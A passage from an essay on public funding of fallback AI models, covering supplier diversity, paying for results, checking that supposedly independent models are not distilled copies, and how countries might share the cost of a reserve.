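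In Britain, some of the debate is about whether the country needs its own AI companies. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) describes a call for ministers to invest urgently in domestic firms. Wraight reports that techUK, a technology trade body, thinks the financial sector can keep control without owning the technology, as long as it has a choice of suppliers. A domestic supplier would be useful if a foreign government cut off access. A supplier's nationality matters much less than how its system works and where it runs if the problem is a data center failure or an error learned from common training data.

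### Could officials fund the wrong alternative?

Officials may fund the wrong projects, or keep funding a poor one because it creates jobs. The choice can be hard even for experts. Three organizations studied a second engine for the F-35 fighter and reached different conclusions, and Congress funded the engine for four years against the Pentagon's wishes.

Governments can reduce this problem by paying for results instead of choosing a design. In an auction for standby capacity, any developer could win if its model did the required work and started within an hour when tested without notice. Developers would then bear the cost of approaches that didn't work, but they need to know that somebody will buy the result. After the Pentagon ended the program for a second F-35 engine in April 2011, General Electric and Rolls-Royce kept developing the engine with their own money, but gave up that December.

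Paying for results works less well for rare errors that nobody has found, because a test can't include them. Officials would still have to guess which differences in data or design might matter. They could fund a few alternatives instead of one, although Kortum's point about critical mass suggests that each would need enough money to make progress.

### Copies sold as alternatives

If a government pays for independent models, suppliers have a reason to present near-copies as independent. Suppose a supplier saves $1 million a year by adapting the leading model instead of developing its own, and the buyer would discover this only if both models failed together. If the chance of that is 2% a year, a penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter the supplier, and a penalty that large would bankrupt a small one.

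The buyer therefore has to check before paying. It can ask which model the supplier started from, whose outputs the supplier used for training, and which data centers and cloud companies it relies on. It can then test the supplier's model on cases that the leading model gets wrong. In the earlier scan example, an independent model caught 90% of the leading model's errors and a distilled one caught only 40%. A contract that paid for each error caught would pay the independent model's supplier more than twice as much, and nobody would have to decide how different two models must be.

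A distilled model can still be worth paying for as protection against outages, so contracts should name the failure that each fallback protects against instead of calling it "independent". A regulator could check each model once and publish the result, which would be cheaper than having every bank and hospital investigate for itself. The regulator would need legal power to demand the information from developers, like the power British regulators have over critical suppliers.

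### Waiting for other countries to pay

Countries may also leave each other to pay, as Blomquist and colleagues warn they may do with AI safety. Suppose an international reserve costs 100 a year and is worth 80, 60 and 40 to three countries. It is worth 180 to them together, but none of them would build it alone because it is worth less than 100 to each.

If the reserve were worth 150 to the first country, that country would pay for it even if the others contributed nothing. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility, known as a "privileged group". Norway did something similar when it paid for the seed vault and let other countries use it.

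Countries also have selfish reasons to pay for AI fallbacks. In an emergency, a country that relies on somebody else's reserve may be last in line. The ban on Fable 5 made this risk more visible. In July 2026, a British parliamentary committee cited recent US restrictions as a sign that foreign powers could cut off access to important technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

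Smaller countries could share a reserve and promise emergency capacity only to those that pay. In the example with values of 80, 60 and 40, they could contribute about 44, 33 and 22. They would have to agree in advance who gets served first if they all need it at once, and they might find it hard to refuse a foreign hospital whose government hadn't paid. Free-riding would remain a bigger problem for research on which models fail together, because every country can use the results once somebody publishes them.

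Blomquist and colleagues warn that large powers acting separately may provoke each other into racing. National reserves could add to that race if each power tried to build the world's best model and called it a fallback. A reserve deliberately kept some way behind the best models would be cheaper and would give rivals less reason to respond.
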